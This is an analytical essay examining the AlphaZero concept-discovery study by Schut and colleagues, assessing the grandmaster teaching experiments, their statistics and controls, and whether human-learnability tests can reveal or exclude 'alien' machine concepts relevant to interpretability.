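An essay on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, gives a second, plainer reason for 9.Bg5. If White plays 9.Be3 at once, Black can exchange knights on f3 and prepare to advance a pawn to f5, with a good position. That advance is weaker when Black has a pawn on h6, so White's detour would make sense even without the queen sacrifice.

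In another Phase 1 puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves the queen to d2 on move 21. The move has no immediate effect, but five moves later in AlphaZero's main line, White pushes the pawn in front of his own king to a square where Black's queen can capture it with check. Human players learn not to push such pawns because they shelter the king, but giving up this one opens the position at a bad time for Black. The grandmaster missed the queen move too, and after studying AlphaZero's line called the pawn push "not natural".

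After Phase 2, the same grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in two of the four new puzzles. Both were bishop moves, 24.Bb3 for White and 22...Bc6 for Black.

It is hard to say what the player had learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as, roughly, using small tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to improve the position of one's own pieces and prevent the opponent's plans. They warn that this description may be incomplete and that the exact link between the two Phase 1 puzzles may not be clear. To relate the concept to familiar ones, they fitted a graph that connects concept vectors according to how strongly they are related and how often they occur together. The graph connected AlphaZero's concept to White's space, meaning how much of the board White controls, and to recapturing material. Neither connection narrows down the concept much, since many chess plans gain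 space or win back material at some point. The connection to White's space is also hard to interpret because one of the two moves the grandmaster found was Black's.

The Lichess essay questions how much concept learning took place. It argues that people often know a concept and notice that it applies, but reject the move because they miss something in the variations that follow. The grandmasters may have overlooked AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well than it does. The first puzzle fits this explanation. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that every strong player knows the idea of provoking a pawn move near the king. The grandmaster lacked a reason to think it worked here, and the best reason was a queen sacrifice four moves later.

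An hour with AlphaZero's lines cannot have made anyone a much better calculator, so if weak calculation were the only problem, the scores should not have risen in Phase 3 except by luck. The teaching could have changed what the players thought worth calculating, which might or might not amount to a new concept. Luck could also explain the rise for this particular concept. If a player can solve two of eight puzzles, and four puzzles are randomly assigned to each phase, both solved puzzles will fall in Phase 3 about one time in five. The researchers chose to display this example out of 13.

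### A concept that one player did not learn

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues report a failure alongside this success. In Phase 1, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move 33.g4, a pawn advance on the right side of the board from White's view. In Phase 3, after studying AlphaZero's lines, the same player missed 18.a4, a pawn advance on the far left edge, much earlier in the game.

To a non-player the two moves look alike, because White pushes a pawn in each. A grandmaster learns almost nothing from that resemblance, because players advance pawns in every game for many different reasons, and two advances on opposite sides of the board, fifteen moves apart, may have nothing in common. If one idea does lie behind both moves, the player had to work it out from four examples with no hint about which ones went together.

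The failure may have occurred because the concept is hard for people or because the second puzzle was harder than the first. The preprint's possible reasons for the varied results include differences in puzzle difficulty, differences in how teachable the concepts are, and overthinking. There may also have been no single concept to learn, because a concept vector can fit two positions by coincidence. The machine teachability filter makes this less likely, but it tested whether a student network improved on average over a set of prototypes, which could happen even if a few of them didn't illustrate the concept. Schut and colleagues also show an uninformative puzzle, and one such puzzle makes up a quarter of the teaching material when a concept has four examples.

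In the same appendix they remark that some concepts may be intrinsically hard for humans. The study cannot confirm or refute this because each concept went to a single player, so a concept that nobody could learn would produce the same result as one that this player did not learn in an hour. Five concepts showed no gain, and the evidence for each is one person's answers to eight puzzles or fewer. If a second player had learned any of those five, that would have ruled out the claim that no human could learn it, while a second failure would have suggested that the concept was difficult without showing that it was impossible.

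### Other reasons for the scores to rise

The odds in the table concern only chance, so they don't help determine whether the players learned particular concepts or something more general about how AlphaZero tends to play.

The machine teachability test controlled for this by training some students on random positions. The main text of the journal version has no equivalent control for people. No grandmaster attempted the Phase 3 puzzles after an hour of studying random AlphaZero positions, or without any teaching. This is the most serious weakness in the design, because some of the learning was general even in the networks.

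Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, and that they do not know how much this affected the results. They argue that top players search for such moves all the time and so should be harder to prime than weaker players. That is true of ordinary analysis, but a grandmaster in Phase 1 does not know what kind of answer the researchers want. By Phase 3 the same player has seen 12 or 16 answers and knows that the natural move is often wrong, and that the right one may be a quiet repositioning whose benefit appears much later. This knowledge would help on every puzzle, whatever the concept. The requirement to give a good reason for the move limits the benefit, but a player who looks longer at strange candidate moves will find good reasons more often.

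This explanation is more plausible because the teaching positions were unlabelled. A player had to work out which four positions belonged together to learn a particular concept, but could use all 12 to learn that AlphaZero values piece activity above material or switches readily from one side of the board to the other. Schut and colleagues list both tendencies as differences between AlphaZero's play and human play.

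The score is also limited because it measures agreement with AlphaZero. A player who chose a different move of equal strength would have got no credit, and in one position a grandmaster disputed AlphaZero's choice of a move that leads to a draw. Such a disagreement need not be a human error, because AlphaZero learned to play the best move against itself, while a grandmaster plays against people who get tired and run short of time, and may prefer a move that is difficult for them to answer. Schut and colleagues mention this difference in aims as one possible source of the gap between human and machine play. Some of the grandmasters' missed puzzles may therefore reflect a different aim, and some of their gain may come from adopting AlphaZero's aim during the test.

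Schut and colleagues report no later test, so there is no evidence of whether the learning lasted, and they did not measure whether anyone used the ideas in tournament play. A player might do better on puzzles shortly after seeing similar ones and return to old habits within a week. The study may well also underestimate what these four could learn, because the researchers limited them to an hour, which was all that players of this rank could spare. The researchers expect that more time, or the chance to try moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, could produce deeper understanding.

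In the abstract of the journal version, Schut and colleagues call the human study "preliminary" and the result a proof of concept. Although they call the average gain significant, they say in the body of the paper that a larger study is needed to draw statistical conclusions. Later work has been less careful. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which argues that people need new words for machine concepts, cites the study as showing that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense of "alien", a concept that somebody has learned cannot be alien.

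## The case that learning a concept confirms it is new, and the objections

In an appendix to the preprint, Schut and colleagues describe a grandmaster who solved two more of the four puzzles after studying AlphaZero's lines for a concept about controlling the centre of the board. They take the gain to suggest that the concept "was not part of their existing knowledge and is human-learnable". If the player did learn the concept, people can learn it. The player's success less obviously shows that the concept is new, but there is a good argument that it does.

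### From a doubtful vector to new knowledge

A concept vector may be noise, because an optimisation with thousands of unknowns and a few dozen conditions will return a vector whether or not there is a concept to find. Researchers can test the vector by using it to choose positions for people to study. If it is noise, four positions that fit it have no more in common than any other four hard positions from AlphaZero's games, and studying them gives no particular help with the next four. If someone who studies the first four does better on the next four, the positions probably share something. Whatever they share is usable, because it leads to better moves, and general, because it carries over to positions the person has not seen.

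The argument also relies on the strength of the players who did the learning. Three of the four grandmasters had ratings between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth was between 2600 and 2700. Players at this level study each other's games and the published theory for a living, so they would most likely have already met any idea that was common knowledge among strong players. If one of them misses AlphaZero's moves, studies its lines for an hour and then finds its moves in new positions, the lesson seems to have taught something that top players didn't know.

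This argument relies mainly on what the players do. It doesn't require anyone to describe the concept in words, or experts to judge whether an idea looks new, a kind of judgment Schut and colleagues distrust.

The machine teachability test had already weakened the suspicion that the concepts were noise before any person took part. The preprint's appendix describes a stricter control that the main text leaves out, in which Schut and colleagues drew a random vector and taught a student network with positions that fit it. If they ran the control this way, the student networks learned more from the concept vectors than from noise. Only the human test could show that people can use the information too, and that these people did not already have it.

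A single gain is modest evidence that a player learned something, and it doesn't show what they learned. A player who learned nothing and solved puzzles at the study's average rate would still do better in Phase 3 on about 36% of concepts. If learning lifted the player's chance of solving each puzzle from 25% to 60%, the score would rise about 76% of the time. A rise is then roughly twice as likely with learning as without it, so it roughly doubles the odds that the player learned something. Someone who started at even odds should end up at about two in three.

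### Teaching as a test of what a machine knows

The idea that a machine should prove its knowledge by teaching it is much older than AlphaZero. It comes from Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer who worked on programs that learn games. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) wanted learning programs to produce information that their users could understand, as well as information that was more accurate or cheaper to deliver. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) still focused on the other direction, from humans to machines. They wanted to represent human concepts in machines and to automate the development of concepts from examples, and chess endgames were among their subjects.

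In the same year, Michie set out three criteria for machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner must also express its hypotheses in symbols. An ultra-strong learner must also teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than people who studied only the data.

Researchers mostly ignored the teaching requirement for decades. According to *Ultra-strong machine learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), definitions from the 1990s kept only predictive accuracy because it was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not. Muggleton and colleagues wanted a working definition of comprehensibility to separate communicable from non-communicable knowledge, which is close to the distinction that human learnability is supposed to draw.

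Muggleton and colleagues tested people on rules from inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces rules written in logic. Such a rule might state that x is a grandparent of z if x is a parent of some y and y is a parent of z. Sometimes a program needs a relation that nobody has supplied, so the learning system invents one, which researchers call predicate invention. The invented relation has no meaningful name, much like a concept vector. The first experiment compared how well people understood programs with and without invented relations. Understanding depended on both the program's complexity and whether it contained invented relations.

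For the second experiment, the researchers chose Metagol, a system that might meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion. Participants could not learn a relational concept from examples alone, but they applied it correctly when given Metagol's definition. Muggleton and colleagues infer that some relational concepts are hard for people to acquire but easy to understand once they have an abstract explanation.

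This result helps the argument from learnability to novelty because it shows that an idea can be hard to find even when people learn it easily from a definition. The participants succeeded with the definition, but they had failed to extract the concept from the examples, so their success did not mean that they had it all along. This answers the suspicion that any idea a person can pick up in an hour was already close to what they knew.

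The design also isolates the machine's contribution, because the participants failed without Metagol's definition and succeeded with it. The AlphaZero study has no such comparison. It also falls short of Michie's criterion because a concept vector isn't a hypothesis in symbols that anyone can read, and the grandmasters received no statement of the concept. They studied material closer to the examples that had failed to teach participants in the 2018 experiment, although AlphaZero's lines contain more information than a bare example. If the grandmasters learned anyway, either these concepts are easier to learn from examples than Metagol's was, or the players already had most of what they needed.

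Passing the test is informative because a machine can fail it, even when it writes fluent explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations generated by large language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about.

Passing Michie's comparison shows that the machine can communicate what it has learned, but not that the concept is new. A program that taught schoolchildren long division better than their worksheets did would pass, even though long division is already well known. The criterion compares a taught person with people who have only the data, and all of them may be novices. Inferring novelty from successful teaching requires the further premise that the pupils were at the frontier of knowledge in the field.

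A machine's discovery can also be new before anybody learns it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits a robot called Adam with being the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to decide between them, and revised the probability of each. Its results were new because biologists had not known them, and nobody had to learn them first. The AlphaZero study's check on what people already knew was its comparison with human games, which the researchers made before any grandmaster took part.

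### Practice, and AlphaZero's taste

The argument holds only if players scored better because they learned the concept. But people often do better on a second test because they took the first, and the study had no control group to measure this effect. However, these players have solved chess puzzles since childhood, so two more hours cannot have made them much better at solving puzzles in general.

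The grandmasters could still have learned one concept with the help of another, since each studied three or four in the same hour. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai and Langer, 2022) found a pair of tasks that people understood better in one order than in the reverse, and a case in which machine explanations of an earlier task improved understanding of a later one. In a previous study of game learning, machine explanations sometimes helped people and sometimes harmed them, so the lines may have done harm on the two concepts where scores fell. Four puzzles per phase are too few to test either possibility.

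*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes a design that controls for practice. Groups of people played for points over several generations. In some populations, the players of Generation 1 learned from machine players, while others contained only people. The two kinds did not differ in Generation 0. From Generation 1 to Generation 4, players in the populations with machines more often made moves that a machine would have made. The regression coefficient for the difference was −1.16 in Generation 1 and −0.66 in Generation 4 (negative because the human-only populations matched the machines less), so the gap narrowed but didn't close. Practice alone can't explain the gap, because the human-only populations had practised too.

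A related worry is that the grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero's preferences. This would matter little if AlphaZero's move were always clearly the best one. Schut and colleagues let AlphaZero play itself from each position and kept the position only if the results agreed with its estimate. They also rejected positions where the predicted outcome changed along the lines they showed. However, they did not require the chosen move to stand out from the alternatives, because AlphaZero's estimates are noisy and requiring a clear gap between moves would have selected mostly tactical puzzles and removed interesting strategic ones. In some puzzles, therefore, a player might have had to share AlphaZero's preference between two good moves to be marked correct.

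One could reply that a preference which generalises and wins more games is knowledge by the study's own definition. That works only if the preferred moves are stronger, and the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, not the strength of the moves. The players' comments support a better reply. Schut and colleagues note in the preprint that in Phase 3 the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. A player who was just trying to guess the examiner's answer would have written down the stranger move. These players apparently still chose the moves they believed in, and the researchers suspect that they fell back on familiar strategies.

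### New concepts, or old ones weighed differently

Another objection is that a grandmaster who studies AlphaZero's lines may learn to weigh familiar concepts differently without learning a new one. Beginners learn to control the centre in the opening, bring their pieces into play and get the king to safety. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues trace players' biases about which concepts matter to rules like these, which nobody taught AlphaZero.

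The centre-control concept fits this description closely. In one of its Phase 3 puzzles, AlphaZero moves a knight that is already in play, and two moves later it returns the other knight to its starting square. Both moves go against the advice to finish bringing the pieces into play and to secure the king, but they serve another golden rule, control of the centre. A beginner's book contains all three rules, and AlphaZero's contribution is how much weight it gives one of them against the other two.

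The concept that a grandmaster failed to learn has a similar structure. Schut and colleagues describe it as playing for space with less material than the opponent. They attribute AlphaZero's stronger moves to its different priorities, since people tend to put more weight on things like early king safety. The grandmaster surely already knew what space and king safety were.

The grandmasters' comments are mixed. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to sacrifice a bishop for an attack, a line that ends in a draw, while AlphaZero kept White's advantage with a small pawn move. The grandmaster called the sacrifice "too emotional" and AlphaZero's choice "technically strong", but still within the "human perspective". Elsewhere a grandmaster described one of AlphaZero's bishop moves as "something new". Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that depart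 from traditional principles. They write that players know the elements of the concept behind the provocative bishop move 9.Bg5 individually from other contexts, and that the novelty is in applying them together in these positions.

The researchers' graph of concept vectors bears on how far the new concepts reduce to familiar ones. To build it, they gave each position a score on each concept. For concepts about plans, they combined the scores along AlphaZero's chosen line. They then tried to predict each concept's score from the scores of all the others:

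s_c ≈ Σₖ βₖ sₖ,

with a penalty that keeps the coefficients βₖ small. Wherever a coefficient was significant at the 5% level, they drew a link from concept k to concept c. They used 2,000 positions from human games and 2,000 from AlphaZero's.

Links between the concepts are common. Of 1,371 vectors, Schut and colleagues dropped 580 because they were almost perfectly correlated with others. Among the remaining 791, 180,609 of the 625,681 possible links (29%) are present, so the average concept receives about 228.

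This is weaker evidence than it looks that AlphaZero's concepts are rearrangements of familiar ones. The 29% covers all the vectors in the graph, including links between human-labelled concepts, so it does not describe the new concepts in particular. A test at the 5% significance level would also produce about 31,000 links even if no two concepts were related. Links can also be very weak. In an ordinary regression with 2,000 positions and 790 other concepts, a coefficient can be significant when it accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation that the other concepts leave unexplained.

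Schut and colleagues tested whether the links between concepts are meaningful. They taught a student network one concept, then tested it on concepts linked to that one and on unlinked concepts. They subtracted the scores of a student trained on random data, in case the linked concepts were simply easier. The student improved significantly more on the linked concepts, so the links seem to reflect knowledge that carries over from one concept to another, at least for a network.

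Links to familiar concepts do not seem to track what people can learn, though this rests on only two examples. A grandmaster improved on the concept behind 9.Bg5, which has links to space and to recapturing material. But the concept that a grandmaster failed to learn also has such links, a positive one from rook activity and a negative one to king safety.

A concept can be new even if its parts are familiar. Someone who knows what a parent is but has never considered the parents of parents acquires a new concept on learning "grandparent", even though its definition uses only the old one. Most definable concepts are combinations of earlier ones, so if a combination could never be new, adults would hardly ever learn a new concept.

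It matters more whether the familiar concepts fully account for the new one. If AlphaZero's score for a new concept always equalled twice its score for space minus its score for king safety, someone who had both old concepts and the right weights would already have all of the new one. If even the best weighting of the old scores left half of the variation in the new score unexplained, then either the old concepts interact in a more complicated way or the new one contains something else. The graph can't distinguish the first case from the second, because it shows which coefficients are significant but not how much of a new concept the human-labelled concepts explain together.

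Reweighting familiar concepts and learning a new one should also help in different positions. A player who learns to value material less will choose differently wherever material conflicts with another consideration, while one who learns a specific pattern will improve only where that pattern occurs. The student networks improved on random positions as well as on their own concept's prototypes, so they may have done some of both. Nobody has made this comparison for the grandmasters.

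### The right moves from a different idea

A grandmaster may also have found AlphaZero's moves through an idea that AlphaZero doesn't use. Four examples can illustrate many ideas, and nobody compared what the players learned with the concept vector. The marking identified correct moves that players explained with wrong reasons, but a player's reason can be sound and still differ from AlphaZero's.

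In two cases in the preprint, a player found the move but not the whole plan. In the centre-control puzzle from Phase 3, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's first knight move but missed the idea of bringing the other knight back. In the Phase 1 puzzle about playing for space, the grandmaster found the pawn advance to g4 and understood the general plan, but did not think of placing the queen on g2 behind the advancing pawns. The move matches in both cases, and the score does not measure how much of the plan the player found.

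Machine teachability has the same gap, because it also compares moves rather than activations. So neither the machine test nor the human test checked whether the learner's concept was the same as the teacher's.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* reports the experiment with human and machine populations. It counts matching moves and also gives the fraction of players who could put the machines' strategy, which involved deliberately accepting losses, into words. The experimenters could judge these descriptions because they knew the strategy. AlphaZero's concepts have no agreed statement to compare a player's words with, only the researchers' own rough descriptions.

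The argument for novelty can survive this objection because it doesn't need the player and AlphaZero to share a concept. If a player used to miss certain moves and now finds them, they have gained a new idea, wherever it came from. Two ideas that recommend the same move in every position are arguably the same for practical purposes, but eight puzzles are far too few to establish that the player's idea and AlphaZero's match in this way. The objection is more damaging to the claim that learning validates the *vector*, because a grandmaster's own idea, prompted by AlphaZero's lines, would raise the score just as well.

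### Which kind of newness is left

Learning a concept supports the claim that it was new to the person who learned it. A grandmaster who misses AlphaZero's moves, studies its lines and then finds more of its moves has probably gained a way of choosing moves that they either lacked or had but did not use in such positions.

Schut and colleagues go further when they write that the player who improved on the 9.Bg5 concept may have learned it, "thereby expanding H with (M-H)". If H is what humanity knows, it expands only if nobody had the idea before. One grandmaster's failure is some evidence that an idea was not common knowledge, but a rival may have known it. Each concept went to a single player, so the study did not test whether the other three would have solved the same puzzles immediately.

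The evidence that an idea was missing from the record of human play comes from the novelty score. The researchers calculated it before the grandmasters saw anything, and it would have been the same if all four had learned nothing. A concept with a low score would also not become new if a grandmaster learned it.

Much of the dispute about weights depends on what counts as new. Schut and colleagues count new connections between existing concepts as part of M−H. In the journal version, they also argue that an idea related to known ones can still be new when it arises in a particular arrangement of pieces, with its own considerations. On this definition, a player who has only learned to weigh space against material differently has learned something new, and the objection is only about the word "concept". This definition is defensible for chess, where much of a player's strength lies in knowing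 when a familiar idea applies.

If a better weighting of familiar ideas counts as a new concept, new concepts are easy to find. AlphaZero beats every human player, and much of its strength seems to lie in its network, so it very likely weighs at least some familiar ideas better than people do. It would be a much bigger discovery if AlphaZero had a concept built from ideas that people lack. Schut and colleagues say that a truly novel concept may require a new word, but they use existing chess vocabulary to describe the concepts they taught.

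## The case that a learnability test excludes alien concepts

AlphaZero may have concepts that no person could learn. If it does, a study that tests whether people can learn a concept will never confirm any of them.

1. An alien concept matters to the machine's behaviour, and no human could come to understand it.
2. A concept passes a test of human learnability only if some person has learned it.
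3. So no concept that passes the test is alien.
4. This is true whether the network has no alien concepts or thousands, so the concepts that pass do not reveal how many there are.

The third step follows from the definitions. A real test can give a wrong result, because a player may be lucky or may learn an easier idea that leads to the same moves, but even then nobody would have learned the alien concept. The fourth step is the one with practical consequences. Four grandmasters improved on concepts from a superhuman program, but those successes alone don't show that people can learn such programs' concepts in general.

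### Two networks with the same results

Suppose researchers extract 1,000 candidate concepts from each of two networks. In the first network 50 of the candidates are alien, and in the second 800 are. The machine teachability and novelty filters keep 17 candidates from each network, about the rate in the AlphaZero study, and people learn all 17. Since none of these is alien, the filters kept 17 of the first network's 950 learnable candidates (1.8%) and 17 of the second network's 200 (8.5%). The researchers can't see this difference because nobody tried to teach people the 983 candidates rejected from each network. For both networks, they would report 1,000 candidates, 17 that passed the filters and 17 that people learned.

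Failures in the human test wouldn't settle the matter either. In a perfect human test, with unlimited time and pupils, people might learn 12 of the 17 survivors and fail on the other five because those really are alien. The two networks could still give identical results.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Alien candidates | 50 | 800 |
| Learnable candidates | 950 | 200 |
| Alien candidates that pass the machine filters | 5 (10%) | 5 (0.6%) |
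| Learnable candidates that pass the machine filters | 12 (1.3%) | 12 (6%) |
| Survivors that people learn | 12 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

Let a be the number of alien candidates, p the fraction of them that pass the machine filters, and q the fraction of learnable candidates that pass. The perfect human test gives a·p = 5 and (1,000 − a)·q = 12. These two equations have three unknowns, and any a from 5 to 988 satisfies them.

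Researchers have no good reason to assume that p = q, though doing so would let them estimate a. The alien share of the candidates would then equal the alien share of the survivors, 5 in 17, or about 290 of the 1,000. But some of what makes a concept hard for a network to learn from examples probably makes it hard for people too. In that case p is smaller than q, and the estimate is too low. Real candidates also include noise, which is neither alien nor learnable, and researchers can't tell how much from the filters' rejection rate.

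### Restrictions on the search

Schut and colleagues narrowed the set of possible concepts before they tried to teach any, though their definition of a concept was less restrictive than it might have been. They note that existing definitions range from a high-level feature that humans can understand to an abstract idea. Under the first, an alien concept would be a contradiction in terms. Their own definition requires that a concept can be transferred to another agent, which excludes anything AlphaZero can't pass on. But that agent may be a network, so an alien concept could still qualify.

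The search covers only concepts that correspond to directions in the activations. The assumption that networks store concepts this way rests on past successes with linear probes and related tools, but most of those successes involved human concepts that people had already labelled. Nobody can run the same check on alien concepts, because nobody could supply the labels. Networks might store human-like concepts as directions and stranger ones in some other way. There is no evidence that they do, but the probes would have worked just as well if they did, and the search would miss the stranger concepts.

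The preference for sparse vectors is a further limit. With a margin added, the optimisation is a linear program, so if a solution exists, there is one with no more non-zero entries than inequalities. A ten-step line gives fifty inequalities, so the method never needs more than fifty activations, or 0.3% of those at layer 19. If AlphaZero spreads a concept over several hundred activations, the method will probably return a sparser substitute that satisfies the same inequalities. People might find the substitute easier to learn than the original. But a familiar concept could be spread out in the same way, so it is hard to say whether sparsity excludes alien concepts more often than familiar ones.

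The search also looks for one concept behind each plan, and the chosen line must score at least as high on it as the rejected line at every step. Suppose the chosen line scores 1, 2 and 5 on some concept over three steps, while the rejected line scores 2, 2 and 2. Giving something up to get more of it later is normal in chess, but this concept fails at the first step, so the search will settle on another direction. The search may also miss a concept that matters only in combination with others. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may contain several concepts and suggest studying how they relate. An alien concept could plausibly make sense only as part of a large web of unfamiliar ones, so the limit of one concept per plan may matter more here than sparsity does.

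Searching only positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagree removes much of ordinary chess, which leaves more room for alien concepts. But it also removes any that both versions had already mastered. AlphaZero did not build on human chess, so there is no particular reason to expect that it learned its strangest concepts last.

The choice of layers near the network's output may have favoured strange concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different chess network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They adapted the AlphaZero study's sparse-vector method to look for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. In the early layers, the sparse vectors detected well-defined concepts with around 80–85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was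 typically between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give 50% if half of the positions contained the concept. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations".

Lomasov and colleagues use "alien" more loosely than Ayonrinde and Jaburi do. They found that six human labels fit the deeper layers badly. They did not try to teach people what those layers represent instead, so people might be able to learn it. They also claim that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable at chess, but they compared layers within one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones. Deep layers don't always lose human concepts. The sparse vectors for strategic themes still worked well at layer 19 of AlphaZero, though on a somewhat different measure.

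### What a network can learn and people might not

Machine teachability excludes concepts that the student network can't learn from a small set of prototypes. The student is unusually well prepared, because it has the same design as its teacher and has already had part of the same training. The filter could therefore keep a concept that networks of this design learn easily but people can't learn at all.

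Networks and people also learn differently. A student network is given the teacher's probability for every move, while a grandmaster sees only a few lines for each position. The network might easily learn a concept made up of small changes to the weights of several hundred features, but a grandmaster might find it impossible.

The concepts that the machine teachability filter removed are just as hard to classify. It removed some because AlphaZero learned them so early that no student lacked them, but people could still find these impossible to learn. It removed others because a student failed to learn them, but some of these may have been noise, and people might have learned others from a better explanation. So alien concepts could be among both the 976 of every 1,000 candidates that the filter removed and the 24 that it kept.

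The novelty filter probably raised the share of alien concepts, since it was designed to remove concepts already found in human games. It could also have removed some alien concepts by mistake, if human players had reached the relevant positions without understanding them.

The human study was a real test because Schut and colleagues had not chosen the 13 concepts by whether people could learn them, so the grandmasters could have failed on all of them. The results are weak evidence about the concepts that survived the machine filters. By the earlier estimates, a score rises 36% of the time without learning and 76% of the time with it. If all 13 concepts had been alien, eight or more scores would still have risen about 6% of the time. If each concept had an even chance of being alien, that would have happened 46% of the time.

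So it is unlikely that nearly all the survivors were alien, but half of them could have been. Exactly eight rises are almost twice as likely if half the concepts are alien (21%) as if the players learned all 13 (11%). This comparison is weak evidence, because it depends on the assumed size of the learning effect, and a difficult but learnable concept would produce the same failures as an alien one. General practice with AlphaZero's style would also raise scores on alien concepts.

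Even perfect results would have left some doubt, because if one in ten of the surviving concepts were alien, a random sample of 13 would include none of them about a quarter of the time.

### What the human study could exclude

Schut and colleagues screened the prototypes before giving them to the players. They screened individual positions, and each concept needed eight puzzles, so the screening could exclude a whole concept only by leaving fewer than eight. It more likely removed part of a concept. For example, they rejected positions where the predicted outcome changed along the line, and these may include the cases where a plan's value is hardest to see. A player who learns a concept from its clear cases might not be able to learn the rest of it.

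The limit of one hour has a different effect, because it makes the human test much stricter than the definition of an alien concept. The five concepts without gains therefore can't serve as a count of alien ones. Using some of the world's best players partly makes up for this, since an alien concept must defeat every human, including the strongest. (Schut and colleagues suggest that a different group of people might need a teaching method other than prototypes.)

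The machine filters, not the players' scores, removed concepts from the study, and the grandmasters' results cover 13 of those that remained. Human learnability excludes alien concepts only if someone uses it to decide which machine concepts are genuine, and treats any that people have not learned as noise or failed extractions. A real alien concept that passed every machine filter would then be rejected along with the meaningless vectors.

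### From "human grasp" to "the frontier"

The 2023 preprint describes the result differently from the journal version. Its phrase "ultimately not beyond human grasp" could mean that people can grasp some of AlphaZero's extra knowledge or all of it. The study supports the first reading if the grandmasters improved because they learned the concepts. It can't support the second, because it removed nearly all the candidate concepts before any person saw them and never searched the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge.

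In the journal abstract, Schut and colleagues say the grandmasters' improvement suggests the concepts are "at the frontier of human understanding". This is closer to what the design can show, because it refers only to the concepts the players studied, not to AlphaZero's knowledge in general. Top players should mostly miss a concept at the frontier without help but be able to learn it with help. The results fit this, since the players solved a quarter of the puzzles before the teaching and almost half afterwards. But even this wording is a little too strong, because it covers all 13 concepts and the players' scores didn't rise on five of them.

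Some of the broader claim remains in the journal version. In its introduction, Schut and colleagues hypothesise that M−H "exists and can be taught to humans", and say they validate this by teaching new concepts to grandmasters. They don't say whether they mean all of M−H or part of it, but success with a few concepts can show only that part of it is teachable.

### A search for useful concepts

Schut and colleagues have a good reply to the charge that they missed the alien concepts. Their stated aim was to improve human experts' skills by having AI systems teach people, not to count AlphaZero's concepts. A concept that nobody can learn is useless for that purpose, however much it contributes to AlphaZero's strength. They also write that they found "a subset of all possible concepts", and that they left out non-linear concepts and plans with several concepts.

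Their choice of pupils fits this aim. They recruited top grandmasters partly because M−H might fall within the grandmasters' zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help from someone more capable. An alien concept is by definition outside everyone's zone, so the researchers would not expect their search to find one.

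Some narrowing was also unavoidable because every extraction method assumes something about what concepts look like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a human interpreter's prior ideas a legitimate part of those assumptions, because the explanations are for humans. They also recommend more work on what makes explanations accessible to people, and cite the preprint of the AlphaZero study as an example.

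The reply defends the study well, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the study as evidence about machine knowledge as a whole. It is also in tension with the journal version, where the researchers criticise earlier interpretability work for trying to "shoehorn" M into M∩H, and say that studying AlphaZero's games by hand means analysing M through the lens of H. Their own search improves on this because it doesn't need human labels. But if a concept counts as validated only when people learn it, human abilities again limit what researchers can discover.

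The comparison of ranks avoids this problem, because the number of directions in a set of games doesn't depend on whether anybody can learn what they represent. Alien concepts could therefore have contributed to the higher ranks of AlphaZero's games, but learnable concepts and meaningless directions could have too.

### Why the number of alien concepts matters

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that general intelligences built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. The AlphaZero study didn't try to find out whether this is true. They regard some version of the conjecture as a precondition for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network by the causal steps of its internal computation. If people can't understand most of a network's concepts, they write, it isn't clear how this research could proceed.

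Under their standard for an explanation, even a few alien concepts could be a serious problem. A causal explanation, as they define it, has to run from input to output without unexplained gaps. It is faithful to a network to the extent that it gets the activations right at every layer, not only the output. If one vital step in the computation uses an alien concept, people could follow the explanation before and after that step, but they would not understand the step itself.

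A grandmaster can score higher by using their own idea that leads to AlphaZero's moves, even if that idea misdescribes the steps AlphaZero takes to reach them. Success in the human test can therefore conceal an alien concept if the player has found an easier substitute for it.

The conjecture is about important concepts, so it matters how much a network's play depends on its alien concepts, as well as how many it has. In the earlier example, the first network had 50 alien candidates and the second had 800. If the 50 decided most of the games, while the 800 together affected one move in a hundred, the first network would be a bigger problem for interpretability researchers. In the main text of the journal version, Schut and colleagues do not measure how much of AlphaZero's play depends on the concepts they kept or on those they discarded.

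This matters beyond chess because some researchers study the insides of networks to make AI systems safer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability researchers should reconsider their focus if there are convincing arguments against even a weak version of their conjecture, that people can understand most of a network's important behaviour. Eight improved scores from a program that only plays board games are very weak evidence either way.

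## Whether any concept could be beyond human learning

If humans could learn every possible concept, a learnability test would have nothing to exclude. Philosophers argued about the limits of human thought long before AlphaZero, and some doubt that the idea of a concept humans could never learn even makes sense. Most of their examples come from foreign languages, physics and consciousness, so it isn't obvious how their arguments apply to chess. Whether such concepts are possible also depends on what "unlearnable" means, because the word covers at least four claims of very different strength.

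### Four strengths of "unlearnable"

People can learn some concepts, such as calculus, but not in an hour. The five concepts on which the grandmasters made no gain may have been like this.

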